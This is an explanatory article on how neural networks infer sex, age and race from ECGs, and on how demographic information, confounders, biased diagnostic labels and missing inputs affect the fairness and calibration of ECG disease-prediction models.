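A neural network can usually identify an adult's sex from an ECG. It can also roughly estimate age and distinguish Black from white adults much better than chance. Researchers disagree about why race can be inferred from the ECG. It is often unclear whether a model that detects disease relies on any of this information.

### Sex

In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained an early network to predict age and sex. *Electrocardiographic sex index*, the study of patients at Wake Forest in North Carolina, cites that network's AUROC for sex as 0.97. The Wake Forest network had an AUROC of 0.947 on new patients from the same hospital. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 87%, so it misclassified about 13% of women and 13% of men.

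On the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo data from China, the AUROC was 0.916. The drop could come from the patients' ancestry, their illnesses or the ECG machines. The AUROC for Asian patients at Wake Forest was 0.939, but that estimate comes from only 481 ECGs, and its confidence interval (0.915 to 0.963) includes the 0.916 from the Chinese data.

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* describes determining sex from an ECG as nearly impossible for a cardiologist, but its network was right 89% of the time. To find out which part of the heartbeat mattered, the researchers blanked out one wave at a time. Removing the P wave barely changed the accuracy and removing the T wave changed it only a little, but removing the QRS complex reduced it sharply. A simple formula based on the duration of the QRS complex and the height and timing of its peaks was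 right 73% of the time. The network must therefore also use details of the shape that these standard measurements don't capture.

*Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* instead highlights the T wave in women's ECGs. Its evidence is a heat map, which shows where a network responds strongly but not whether the prediction would change without that part, so the blanking experiment is more convincing. The same study predicted age and body mass index well but had little success with ABO blood type, which suggests that networks can't extract just any personal fact from an ECG.

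The Wake Forest researchers also converted their network's output into an index from 0 (most female) to 1 (most male). A value of 0.72 means that the output was at least as male as those for 72% of the test ECGs. The averages for women and men move closer together with age:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 30 to 44 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 45 to 59 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 60 or over | 0.30 | 0.70 |

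Illness also seems to make the difference less clear. People with mid-range index values had higher rates of death and heart failure over the following year. Age explains some of this, but the link with heart failure remained after the researchers adjusted for age and several other heart conditions.

Sex is much harder to predict in children. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* used 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged one day to 21 years, with separate models for each age group. The best models had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 up to age 12 and about 0.95 from 13 onwards. Prediction worked fairly well in newborns, got worse in infancy and the early school years, and improved shortly before the teens. The improvement around puberty suggests that sex hormones contribute to the ECG differences.

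Researchers have begun to study how the ECG signs of sex change as children develop. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting biological sex across pediatric development with AI-enabled ECG assistance* (2026) describes a 2024 study of this change that was validated at several centres. *ECG Sex Index in children and adolescents* (2026) applied the adult index to 61,930 ECGs from patients in Tennessee aged 18 or under. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Routine heart test can track how kids grow and mature* (2026), an account of the same work, presents the index as a way to track puberty in large datasets that lack hormone measurements.

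### Age

ECG age is the age that a network trained on patients' real ages estimates from an ECG. CODE-15% includes a column of these estimates. In *Association of lifestyle with deep learning predicted electrocardiographic age*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2023) applied a network trained on 1,558,415 Brazilian patients to 44,094 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. ECG age differed from real age by 9.8 years on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.54.

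An error of 9.8 years is large for this group, which had a mean age of 64 and a standard deviation of 8 years. Guessing 64 for everyone would have given an average error of about 6.4 years, assuming a normal distribution. The correlation shows that the network did detect age, but its estimates did not fit the British cohort's narrow age range. Rescaling them to fit would have reduced the average error to roughly 5.4 years.

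Some of the error in ECG age reflects health. Zhang and colleagues divided participants into three equal groups by ECG age minus real age. In the group whose ECGs looked oldest for their age, 31% had high blood pressure, compared with 18% in the group whose ECGs looked youngest. The first group also had 1.74 times the middle group's odds of atrial fibrillation. On average, non-smokers' ECG ages were 2.4 years lower than smokers'. These are group differences, and an error of 9.8 years is too large for a doctor to conclude much from one person's result.

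If a network predicted real age perfectly, the gap between predicted and real age would always be zero and would provide no information about health. ECG age is interesting as a measure of health because ageing and disease produce overlapping patterns in the ECG. This overlap also means that a network trained to detect disease can easily learn signs of age.

### Race in healthy people

Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging AI to Detect ‘Hidden Signals’ in Electrocardiograms* describes a study in *npj Cardiovascular Health* that tested whether a network can distinguish healthy Black and white people by their ECGs. The study used about 10 million ECGs from 1.76 million people, recorded at the organisation's Massachusetts sites between 1971 and 2021. The researchers defined healthy as having no heart or brain disease, and they balanced the data for training. The best network correctly identified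 whether someone was Black or white more than 86% of the time, and did about equally well for women and men.

An earlier race classifier by Noseworthy and colleagues also performed well above chance, but they tested it on patients who had had a heart ultrasound, so differences in illness between racial groups could have helped it. The Massachusetts study removed the most obvious of these differences but could not rule out undiagnosed disease. If Black patients with high blood pressure were less likely to be diagnosed, more of them would have ended up in the "healthy" group.

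The QRS complex was important to the classification. The study's title states that non-genetic factors "determine" the differences, and the researchers give two main reasons. The patterns the network relied on looked similar in Black and white people at birth and diverged with age. The network also did worse in low-income groups, because it misclassified more of the white people in them as Black.

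The income result is the better evidence. If the ECGs of poorer white people look more like those of Black people, the network is probably responding to something related to poverty, such as blood pressure, diet or chronic stress. A purely genetic explanation would hold only if richer and poorer white people also differed in the relevant genes.

The similarity at birth is less persuasive, because genetic effects can appear later. Sex chromosomes are present from conception, but networks predict sex poorly in young schoolchildren and very well in teenagers. A genetic influence on QRS voltage could also emerge as the heart grows.

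### Genetic ancestry in Dallas

*Association of African Ancestry With Electrocardiographic Voltage* looked for a genetic contribution in 2,077 participants from the Dallas Heart Study, which sampled residents of Dallas County, Texas, and deliberately included many Black people. Researchers scanned the participants' hearts with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and measured their body composition. Both measurements matter because a thick heart muscle raises the ECG voltage and tissue between the heart and the electrodes lowers it.

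UT Southwestern, the medical centre behind the study, reports that the researchers used more than 25,000 DNA variations to estimate each person's African ancestry, which averaged 86% among participants who identified as Black. Because the percentage varies between people, the researchers could look for differences among participants who reported the same race. A higher share of African ancestry was associated with higher ECG voltage. Ancestry was also more closely correlated with voltage and with a thick left ventricle than self-reported race was.

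This does not prove that genes cause the higher voltage. Among Black Americans, African ancestry is related to skin colour, which can affect how others treat them and therefore their income, stress and medical care. Mark Drazner, a cardiologist on the study, said that the basis of the differences "remains uncertain" and that it was unknown how much genes or the environment contribute.

The Dallas and Massachusetts findings are compatible, because neither study shows that genes explain all of the difference or none of it. The Dallas study measured voltage, one property of the ECG, while the Massachusetts network could use the whole waveform. Gene variants might raise QRS voltage slightly in adults, and high blood pressure might raise it further in people who live in poor conditions. The network would then use both effects, and its performance would still vary with age and income.

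A better test would measure ancestry, income and blood pressure in the same people and check whether the network's race prediction changes with each one when the other two are held equal. Comparing full siblings would help even more, because they inherit slightly different shares of ancestry but usually grow up in the same home. Morcillo, Munroe and colleagues are developing a network meant to separate demographic from genetic influences on the ECG (*Disentanglement of Demographic and Genetic Factors on the ECG Morphology*). They note that weak genetic signals show up only in people with extreme genetic scores, so such a study would need to be large.

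Race is also a crude way to describe differences between ECGs. *Beyond Racial Categorization in Sports Cardiology*, a review of research on athletes, cites a study in which signs of a thickened heart were more common in Black than in white American football players, but not in Black soccer players. Geographic origin and sex mattered too. A network that learns to infer race from ECGs in one population may therefore be wrong about Black people in another. Sartor, Raimo and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity in ECG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*, call race "a proxy without a mechanism" and want researchers to identify the underlying causes.

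### How small differences add up

A network can recognise race from an ECG even though standard measurements barely differ between racial groups. In the Brazilian study by Pinto Filho and colleagues, the median QRS duration was 92 milliseconds in white, brown and black men. The median T-wave axis (the overall direction of the T wave) was 40 degrees in white men and 34 in black men. This difference was statistically significant, but most white men had values between −12 and 78 degrees, so the axis is almost useless for inferring an individual's race.

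A network can combine many such measurements. Suppose a measurement has a normal distribution in two groups, with the same spread, and the group averages differ by *d* standard deviations. The AUROC for telling the groups apart is then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If *d* is 0.2, the AUROC is 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With *n* independent measurements that each differ by 0.2, the best combination has a difference of 0.2 × √*n*. Twenty-five measurements give an AUROC of 0.76, and a hundred give 0.92. Real ECG measurements are related to each other, so the gain is smaller, but the same principle applies.

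Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that a model could tell Black and white intensive care patients apart using only four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched 844 patients from each group on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The two groups' vital signs differed very little on average, but a model that combined values from the first 24 hours reached an AUROC of 0.74, or 0.78 when patients were matched on exact age instead of within five years.

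### Clues from devices, hospitals and illness

Much of the racial information in the vital signs came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. Skin colour can affect the reading. The oximeter's median reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for white patients, while measurements through an arterial line differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Velichkovska and colleagues trained one model to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and another with arterial readings instead of the oximeter's. The AUROC was 0.72 with the oximeter and 0.60 with the arterial line. For blood pressure, the AUROC was almost the same with an arm cuff (0.64) as with an arterial line (0.63).

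ECG electrodes measure voltage, so skin colour should not affect them the way it affects optical sensors. A model could still infer race from the equipment if hospitals with different patients use different machines. Suppose hospital X has 80 white and 20 Black patients, hospital Y has 20 white and 80 Black patients, and their machines filter the signal differently. A network that recognised only the filter could guess race correctly for 80% of the patients, but it could not distinguish Black patients from white patients within either hospital. Testing within one hospital and one type of machine would expose this, and would be useful for the Massachusetts data, which span several sites and five decades of equipment.

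Clues can also come from parts of a recording unrelated to the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could predict race very accurately from heart MRI scans. The networks responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Their accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but fell when the images were cropped tightly around the heart.

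Illness is another route, because diseases and their treatments leave marks on the heart and are not equally common in every group. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, investigated this with heart-ultrasound videos. They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and then tested them at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles:

| Predicted attribute | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
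|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Black or not (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |

At Cedars-Sinai, 71% of the videos of Black patients came from someone with high blood pressure, compared with 60% of the videos of white patients. For chronic kidney disease, the figures were 41% and 25%. A simple model that received only a list of illnesses distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about the same as the networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos from a single camera angle.

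Duffy and colleagues then changed the mix of patients in the training data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the non-white patients were women, so a network could predict "white" from signs of male sex. The networks appeared to predict race better as the artificial imbalance in sex or age grew, with AUROCs ranging from 0.53 to 0.85. Varying the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex, for which the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

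The experiment shows that a single confounder (a visible characteristic that differs between the groups) can produce apparent race prediction, but not that confounders explain all of it. Matching the racial groups by sex in the ordinary Cedars-Sinai data lowered the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex had contributed little there. Combining four camera angles raised the AUROC for recognising Black patients from 0.60 to 0.72. In the vital-signs study, race remained predictable after matching on age, sex, diagnosis and severity.

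### Containing, encoding and using an attribute

All these experiments trained a network to predict a personal attribute, and they show that the ECG contains information about it. A network trained to detect disease may or may not encode that information. If it does, someone could recover the attribute from the network's internal values, but the disease prediction still might not depend on it.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a network can encode a protected characteristic without using it to predict disease. Most of the network's layers turn the image or ECG into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict the disease. It can therefore give no weight to some of the information in the features, or combine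 the features so that this information cancels out.

The next table shows this with an invented network that has two features. Its last layer adds them to predict disease.

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Woman with the disease | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Man with the disease | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

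The features encode sex perfectly, because subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 always gives 2 for women and −2 for men. But the disease score is 2 for both healthy patients and 6 for both diseased ones, so sex has no effect on it. If the last layer instead counted feature 1 twice, the healthy woman would score 4 and the healthy man 2, so the network would be using sex even though its features were the same.

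To test whether a network encodes sex or race, researchers usually use a probe. They freeze the network's earlier layers, replace the last layer, and train only the new one to predict sex or race. Gichoya and colleagues did this with disease-detection networks for chest X-rays and could predict race from the features. They concluded that such models risk relying on race when they predict disease. Glocker and colleagues repeated the investigation on the same two American collections, which hold more than 300,000 scans, and found that a probe alone can't establish whether a model uses the information. In the invented example, a probe would predict sex perfectly from both versions of the network.

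A probe can also overstate what the network learned, because even an untrained network passes on some information from its input. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much the training on disease added.

Comparing errors between groups gets closer to showing whether a model uses demographic information, but the groups must be comparable. In one of the X-ray collections, 27% of scans of white patients and 16% of scans of Black patients showed fluid around the lungs, and the Black patients were also a few years younger. Glocker and colleagues built new test sets by drawing scans at random, with repeats allowed, so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The differences in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear, so part of the original gap came from the mix of patients. The cause of the rest is less clear, and resampling can't correct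 wrong diagnoses in the labels.

Glocker and colleagues combined this test with two others. They trained networks to predict disease and patient characteristics together, and inspected how the features for each were arranged. If the combination of features that distinguishes diseased from healthy patients also distinguishes racial groups, the two predictions are hard to separate and the model may be using race. If the combinations differ, as the sum and difference do in the table, the model may be safe even though its features encode race.

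For an ECG model that detects structural heart disease, the evidence needed for each claim about sex would be:

| Claim | Test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The ECG contains sex | Train a network to predict sex, with age and illness balanced between women and men | Whether a disease model learns the same patterns |
| The disease model encodes sex | Train a probe on its frozen features | Whether the predicted risk depends on them |
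| The disease model uses sex | Remove the sex-related part of the features and see whether predicted risks change | Whether this harms anyone |

The third test can remove evidence of disease along with information about sex. This would happen if, for example, a thick heart muscle is both a sign of disease and more common in men. A change in predicted risk could then come from losing either kind of information. Comparing women and men with the same heart measurements would reduce this problem.

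Comparing a model's errors across two groups doesn't prove whether it uses an attribute. Using the attribute might improve predictions for both groups and leave their errors equal, and a model that doesn't use it may still have unequal errors because the disease is harder to see in one group.

There is still little evidence on whether encoding demographic attributes leads to unfair performance. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined networks that outline the heart on MRI scans and perform unequally for Black and white people. A simple probe could predict race from the networks' features with high accuracy, and the study calls this encoding a likely cause of the bias. This is plausible, particularly because racial differences were much clearer in the scans than in experts' hand-drawn outlines, but a probe result combined with a performance gap is indirect evidence. In the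 ECG study by Noseworthy and colleagues, race was detectable from the waveform, yet the model for detecting weak hearts ranked patients about equally well in every racial group.

### Deleting the field does not delete the information

Deleting the sex field can leave much of its effect in place if a model can infer sex from the ECG. In the invented clinic from the first section, 20% of the men and 12.5% of the women had structural heart disease. A very crude model whose only input is each patient's sex would predict these two rates. If a developer deleted that field and the model instead inferred sex from the ECG with 87% accuracy, as the Wake Forest network could, the average predicted risk would be 19% for men and 13.5% for women. The gap would shrink from 7.5 to about 5.5 percentage points, so roughly three quarters of it would remain.

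Using inferred sex also introduces errors that using recorded sex doesn't. In this example, 13% of women would receive the men's predicted risk. The Wake Forest index suggests that such errors would be more common among older patients, whose ECGs differ less between the sexes.

Removing the information from the waveform itself is much harder. Blanking the QRS complex would hide much of the information about sex and probably about race, but cardiologists also need the complex to recognise thickened heart muscle or a block in the heart's electrical pathways. A more selective method would have to remove only the parts of the signal that reveal the attribute and are irrelevant to the disease, but some parts may carry information about both.

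Inferring sex from the ECG also affects privacy. Anyone can download the MIMIC-IV-ECG waveforms, and the Wake Forest researchers planned to release the code for their sex classifier freely. A user could therefore guess the sex of most patients without seeing the restricted clinical records that list it.

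## What happens when demographic fields are given to the model as inputs?

Developers often give ECG models the patient's age and sex, but seldom race. Adding age and sex improves performance only slightly when the model is already accurate using the waveform alone. In a large Stanford study that also added race, the models still worked less well for young Black patients. A demographic input can also lead the model to reproduce group differences in how doctors recorded the disease, and the input can be missing or wrong when a hospital runs the model.

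### Early and late fusion

*Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning Models* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of combining a demographic field with an ECG. In early fusion, the field enters the network as an extra channel beside the twelve leads. For patient 0417, who is female, this channel would be a thirteenth row of 5,000 ones. For a man, it would be all zeros.

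In late fusion, the network first reduces the twelve leads to a short list of features. The final layers then calculate the risk from that list with the patient's sex appended.

Early fusion allows sex to affect how the network processes the waveform from the first layer onwards. For example, a filter that detects tall QRS complexes could require a taller complex in a man than in a woman before it responds. With late fusion, the features are the same whatever the patient's sex. If only one layer follows, it calculates

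log-odds of disease = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b* × sex + constant,

where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are features, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are weights. Changing sex from 0 to 1 then multiplies every patient's odds by the same number. If that number is 1.5, a risk of 10% becomes 14% and a risk of 50% becomes 60%. The order of the women among themselves stays the same, and so does the order of the men, so AUROC within each sex cannot change.

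Kaur and colleagues used several final layers, so the effect of sex can vary with the features. For example, a tall QRS complex could affect the output more for a woman than for a man, provided the earlier layers kept information about its height.

### What current models receive

According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system that helped develop EchoNext, the full model takes the waveform, the patient's age and sex, and five ECG measurements (atrial rate, ventricular rate, PR interval, QRS duration and corrected QT interval). A network could in principle calculate all five measurements from the voltages, so only age and sex add information from outside the recording.

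EchoNext-Mini uses the same inputs, and neither model uses race. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* describes rECHOmmend, a 2022 model for structural heart disease that similarly uses age and sex together with the ECG.

*Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* uses age and sex as training targets, not as inputs. The researchers trained a network to fill in hidden parts of each ECG and to predict the patient's age, sex and ECG measurements such as heart rate. After training, the network needs only the waveform, so a missing age cannot affect its diagnosis.

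The researchers trained the network with and without these predictions to measure their effect. AUROC for distinguishing abnormal from normal ECGs was 0.912 with the predictions and 0.909 without. For rare abnormalities, it was 0.896 with them and 0.883 without. The predictions also raised sensitivity for rare abnormalities from 75% to 83%, but specificity fell from 90% to 83%. The gain may not be due to age and sex, because the network was also predicting heart rate and other measurements.

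Training the network to predict sex encourages it to learn features that encode sex, although the researchers describe this training as a step towards "demographic invariance". The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of normal ECGs. With invariant features, it could have done no better than chance. The researchers compared the two versions on common and rare abnormalities but not separately for women and men, so the effect on fairness is unknown.

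### How much age and sex add

In *Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware*, Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained five networks with and without age and sex as inputs. They used PTB-XL to detect several kinds of diagnosis, Chapman-Shaoxing to classify heart rhythms, and MIMIC-IV-ECG to separate normal from abnormal recordings.

Adding age and sex improved four of the five networks only marginally. The best of them already had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on every task, so it could hardly improve. The fifth improved by 7% on PTB-XL, 5% on the Chinese data and 10% on MIMIC-IV-ECG, but its AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.64, far below the others. Its design had won PhysioNet's 2021 competition, so the low scores suggest something went wrong in training. Mbilinyi and colleagues suspect that the network was too large and had too few safeguards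 against memorising its training data. Age and sex therefore helped most where a network had extracted little from the waveform.

The benefit also depends on the diagnosis. *EfficientECG* (2025) examined 32,142 ECGs before adding age and sex to its model. Changes in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, were distributed very differently across ages and sexes. The distribution of normal sinus rhythm did not differ much, so age and sex would help little in identifying it.

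An improvement in overall AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model has become better at ranking patients of the same age. In the earlier invented example, half of the 1,000 older patients and a tenth of the 1,000 younger ones had the disease, and the ECG was equally informative in both groups. Adding the age group as an input has these effects:

| | Waveform only | Waveform and age group |
|---|---|---|
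| AUROC, all patients | 0.825 | 0.886 |
| AUROC, older patients | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| AUROC, younger patients | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Predicted risk, older patient with a strongly abnormal ECG | 72% | 86% |
| Predicted risk, younger patient with a strongly abnormal ECG | 72% | 40% |

The overall AUROC rises because the model now ranks many older patients above younger ones, but the ranking within each age group is unchanged. The more useful improvement is in calibration. The true risks in the last two rows are 86% for the older patient and 40% for the younger one, so the model without age underestimates the older patient's risk and greatly overestimates the younger patient's. A study that reports only the overall AUROC, as Mbilinyi and colleagues do, cannot show whether adding age improved calibration or the ranking within age groups.

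### The Stanford heart-failure study

Kaur and colleagues used ECGs recorded from 2008 to 2018 from 290,252 Stanford patients to predict who would develop heart failure within five years. They excluded anyone who already had the condition. Patients reported their own race, ethnicity and sex when they enrolled at the hospital. Within five years, 50,956 patients (18%) developed heart failure.

The main model received only the waveform. On 160,312 test ECGs, one per patient, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.79 for each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. A gap appeared when the researchers also divided the patients by age. The results for those under 40 were:

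| Group | Test patients | Developed heart failure | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,232 | 127 | 0.69 (0.64–0.75) |
| White, non-Hispanic | 10,095 | 877 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |
| Hispanic | 5,939 | 504 | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |
| Asian | 3,018 | 237 | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |

The difference between young Black and young white patients is 0.11, with a rough 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.17, calculated from the two ranges. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the estimate for Black patients is based on only 127 cases. The gap was clearest among women and much smaller among men, for whom Kaur and colleagues found no significant difference between racial groups.

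The model also underestimated the risk of heart failure in Black patients, especially Black women. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the poor ranking may have occurred because some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that doctors would regard as signs of disease in white patients, and most of the training patients were white.

The researchers then tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
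| Equal numbers of patients from each racial group in the data | The gap among patients under 40 remained, and AUROC did not improve |
| A separate model for each racial group | No improvement |
| A separate model for each age group | No improvement in the differences by age |
| Race and ethnicity, age, sex, or all three as inputs, with early and late fusion | No significant improvement in any group defined by race and age; the racial gap among young patients narrowed |
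| A separate decision threshold for each combination of race, sex and age | F1-scores rose in some groups |

The gap narrowed in the fourth experiment partly because AUROC rose somewhat for young Black patients and partly because it fell for the other young patients. Both changes would improve a measure of equality, but the fall in AUROC benefits nobody.

Kaur and colleagues balanced the data by cutting each group to the size of the smallest, which left 27,176 ECGs. Each separate model also had less data to train on. The researchers acknowledge that this loss of data could have hidden a benefit.

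Young Black women all have the same codes for race and sex, so adding these codes as inputs cannot by itself change how the model ranks these women against each other. It could improve that ranking only if the network learned from examples to interpret their waveforms differently. If the 88,084 training ECGs had the same mix of patients as the test set, they included about 700 from Black patients under 40, of whom about 70 developed heart failure.

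### What the separate thresholds achieved

The F1-score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value / (sensitivity + predictive value).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For the women in the invented clinic, F1 was 0.53 at a threshold of 50%, 0.55 at 25% and 0.52 at 15%, so a developer using F1 to choose the threshold would pick 25%.

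Kaur and colleagues found that a threshold of 20% gave the best F1-score for all patients together. They then looked for the best threshold in each of 32 groups. These are four of the results, with changes in sensitivity and predictive value in percentage points:

| Group | Best threshold | Change in F1 | Change in sensitivity | Change in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women under 40 | 15% | +0.11 | +21 | +3 |
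| Black men over 80 | 10% | +0.08 | +27 | −1 |
| Asian men under 40 | 30% | +0.06 | −7 | +13 |
| White women aged 60 to 80 | 25% | 0.00 | −12 | +5 |

Only six of the 32 groups gained 0.03 or more. Four were groups of Black patients and two were groups of young Asian patients.

The largest gains come from very few people. Of the young Black women in the test set, 61 developed heart failure, so a 21-point gain in sensitivity means about 13 more detected cases. The gain for Black men over 80 is also about 13 cases. F1 did not fall in any group, as one would expect if the researchers chose each threshold on the same patients they used to measure the gain. The thresholds need to be tested on new patients before anyone relies on them.

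The result for young Black women is also odd because predictive value rose when the threshold was lowered from 20% to 15%. It normally falls, since the additional patients have lower risks. The women with predicted risks between 15% and 20% must therefore have developed heart failure more often than those above 20%. This could be chance in a small group, but it also fits the model's poor ranking of young Black patients.

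Maximising F1 can lead to many more missed cases. Of the 3,113 white women aged 60 to 80 who developed heart failure, the higher threshold would miss about 370 more. Fewer of the flagged women would be false alarms, and F1 would stay almost the same. A clinic that considers a missed case worse than an unnecessary ultrasound would reject this change. Kaur and colleagues recommend that users choose their own balance between missed cases and false alarms.

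No published study seems to have repeated these experiments with another hospital's patients. In their related training-mix experiment, Hsieh and colleagues found only small differences between racial groups. But they tested detection of hearts that were already weak, did not use race as an input, and did not divide racial groups by age, the step that revealed the Stanford gap. Kaur and colleagues also cite a 2021 study with a more favourable result, in which race-specific models predicted heart failure better than models shared by all races.

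### When the recorded diagnoses are biased

Demographic inputs can do harm if doctors record a disease less completely in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B have the same ECG pattern, and half of each 1,000 have the disease. Doctors have recorded 90% of these cases in group A but only 60% in group B. A clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk above 40%.

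| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with this ECG pattern | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 500 | 500 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 450 | 300 |
| Predicted risk if the group is an input | 45% | 30% |
| Flagged | Yes | No |
| Predicted risk if the model cannot tell the groups apart | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Flagged | No | No |

With the group as an input, the model learns the rate of recorded disease in each group, and the clinic flags only group A. Without it, the model learns the average of the two rates, and the clinic flags nobody with this pattern. This treats both groups equally, but 500 sick people in each group don't get an ultrasound.

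The same recording rates affect patients at every level of risk. If the group is an input, a patient in group A passes the 40% threshold when their true risk is above 44%, but a patient in group B passes only when it is above 67%. If the model cannot distinguish the groups, the cut-off is 53% for everyone.

The unequal result returns if the network can infer the group from the waveform. Suppose the groups are women and men, and the network identifies sex as accurately as the one in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, which was right for 87% of each sex. It would predict a risk of about 43% for patients it assigns to group A and 32% for those it assigns to group B. The clinic would flag 87% of group A and 13% of group B, even though the developer never supplied sex as an input.

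An ordinary audit would not expose the problem, because it compares predictions with the same incomplete diagnoses. The model with the group as an input would look perfectly calibrated because it predicts the recorded rates of 45% and 30%. The model that cannot tell the groups apart would seem to overestimate risk in group B, although the real risk there is 50%. A developer who trusted the audit would therefore choose the model that underdiagnoses group B.

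If researchers knew the recording rates, they could correct the predictions by dividing 45% by 0.9 and 30% by 0.6, which gives 50% for both groups. This correction requires the group field. To estimate the rates, they would have to examine a sample of patients from both groups regardless of symptoms, for instance by giving each of them an ultrasound.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, which the health systems treated as a stand-in for need. Because they spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, even accurate cost predictions were biased as a measure of illness. Black patients received lower risk scores than white patients who were just as ill,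 as Kaur and colleagues summarise. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and Hsieh and colleagues cite the case as evidence that leaving race out does not prevent this kind of bias.

Heart-failure labels could have a similar flaw. Kaur and colleagues took their labels from health records, and they cite evidence that doctors may miss heart failure more often in Black patients and in women. If doctors do miss more cases in these groups, the model underestimates Black women's risk by even more than the study measured.

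Ultrasound labels reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. EchoNext's developers count a condition as absent if the ultrasound report has no entry for it. This was safe in New York, where doctors checked 50 records per condition and found at most one error in each set. In Boston, where Otabor and colleagues applied the same rule, most patients had no grade for a leaking aortic valve. EchoNext-Mini's AUROC for this condition was 0.730 with the rule and 0.634 among patients who had a grade. Otabor and colleagues think the true value lies between the two. If staff left the entry blank more often for one group, the labels would be biased against that group.

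### Missing and wrong values in use

A model that takes demographic inputs needs them every time it runs. If a value is missing, the software must either refuse to give a result or substitute another value. EchoNext-Mini's software replaces a missing age with the median, which is 64 if each patient is counted once.

In the invented example, a mildly abnormal ECG means a 50% risk for an older patient and a 10% risk for a younger one. If a younger patient's age is missing and the software substitutes an age from the older group, the predicted risk rises from 10% to 50% and the clinic orders an unnecessary ultrasound. If the software substitutes a younger age for an older patient, the clinic may miss a real case. Patients with missing details may also be unusual in other ways, such as having arrived unconscious.

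Elias and Finer replace missing atrial rates and PR intervals with 0 instead of the median. A PR interval of 0 is impossible, but it preserves the information that the interval couldn't be measured. In the Boston data, the PR interval was unmeasurable in 15.3% of patients, most often because of atrial fibrillation. Using the median would make these patients appear to have an ordinary interval.

Substituting 0 at the wrong point can cause errors because the software also rescales each input by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average PR interval were 160 milliseconds and the standard deviation 40, a 0 inserted before rescaling would become −4, an extreme value, while a 0 inserted after rescaling would mean 160 milliseconds. Otabor and colleagues inserted it before rescaling, as the developers' instructions require, and checked that their software gave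 the same outputs as the original.

A more severe problem was that MIMIC-IV-ECG contains no atrial rate for any patient. Each condition's AUROC was the same whether the atrial rate was set to 0 or to the median for everyone, and the average difference between predicted and observed risk changed by at most 0.03. This suggests that EchoNext-Mini does not depend heavily on how users fill in a missing atrial rate. It is weak evidence about the effect of a missing age, because atrial rate can often be read from the waveform, while networks can only roughly estimate age from it.

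Privacy rules create another mismatch. The ages in EchoNext's public data stop at 90, but a hospital's system may record a patient's age as 97. If the system passes that age to the model, the model receives a value that was not in its training data. The problem is worse for a model trained on unaltered PTB-XL ages, because it learned to associate 300 with the oldest patients and had no training examples with an age of 93. The hospital's software should change ages in the same way as the training data.

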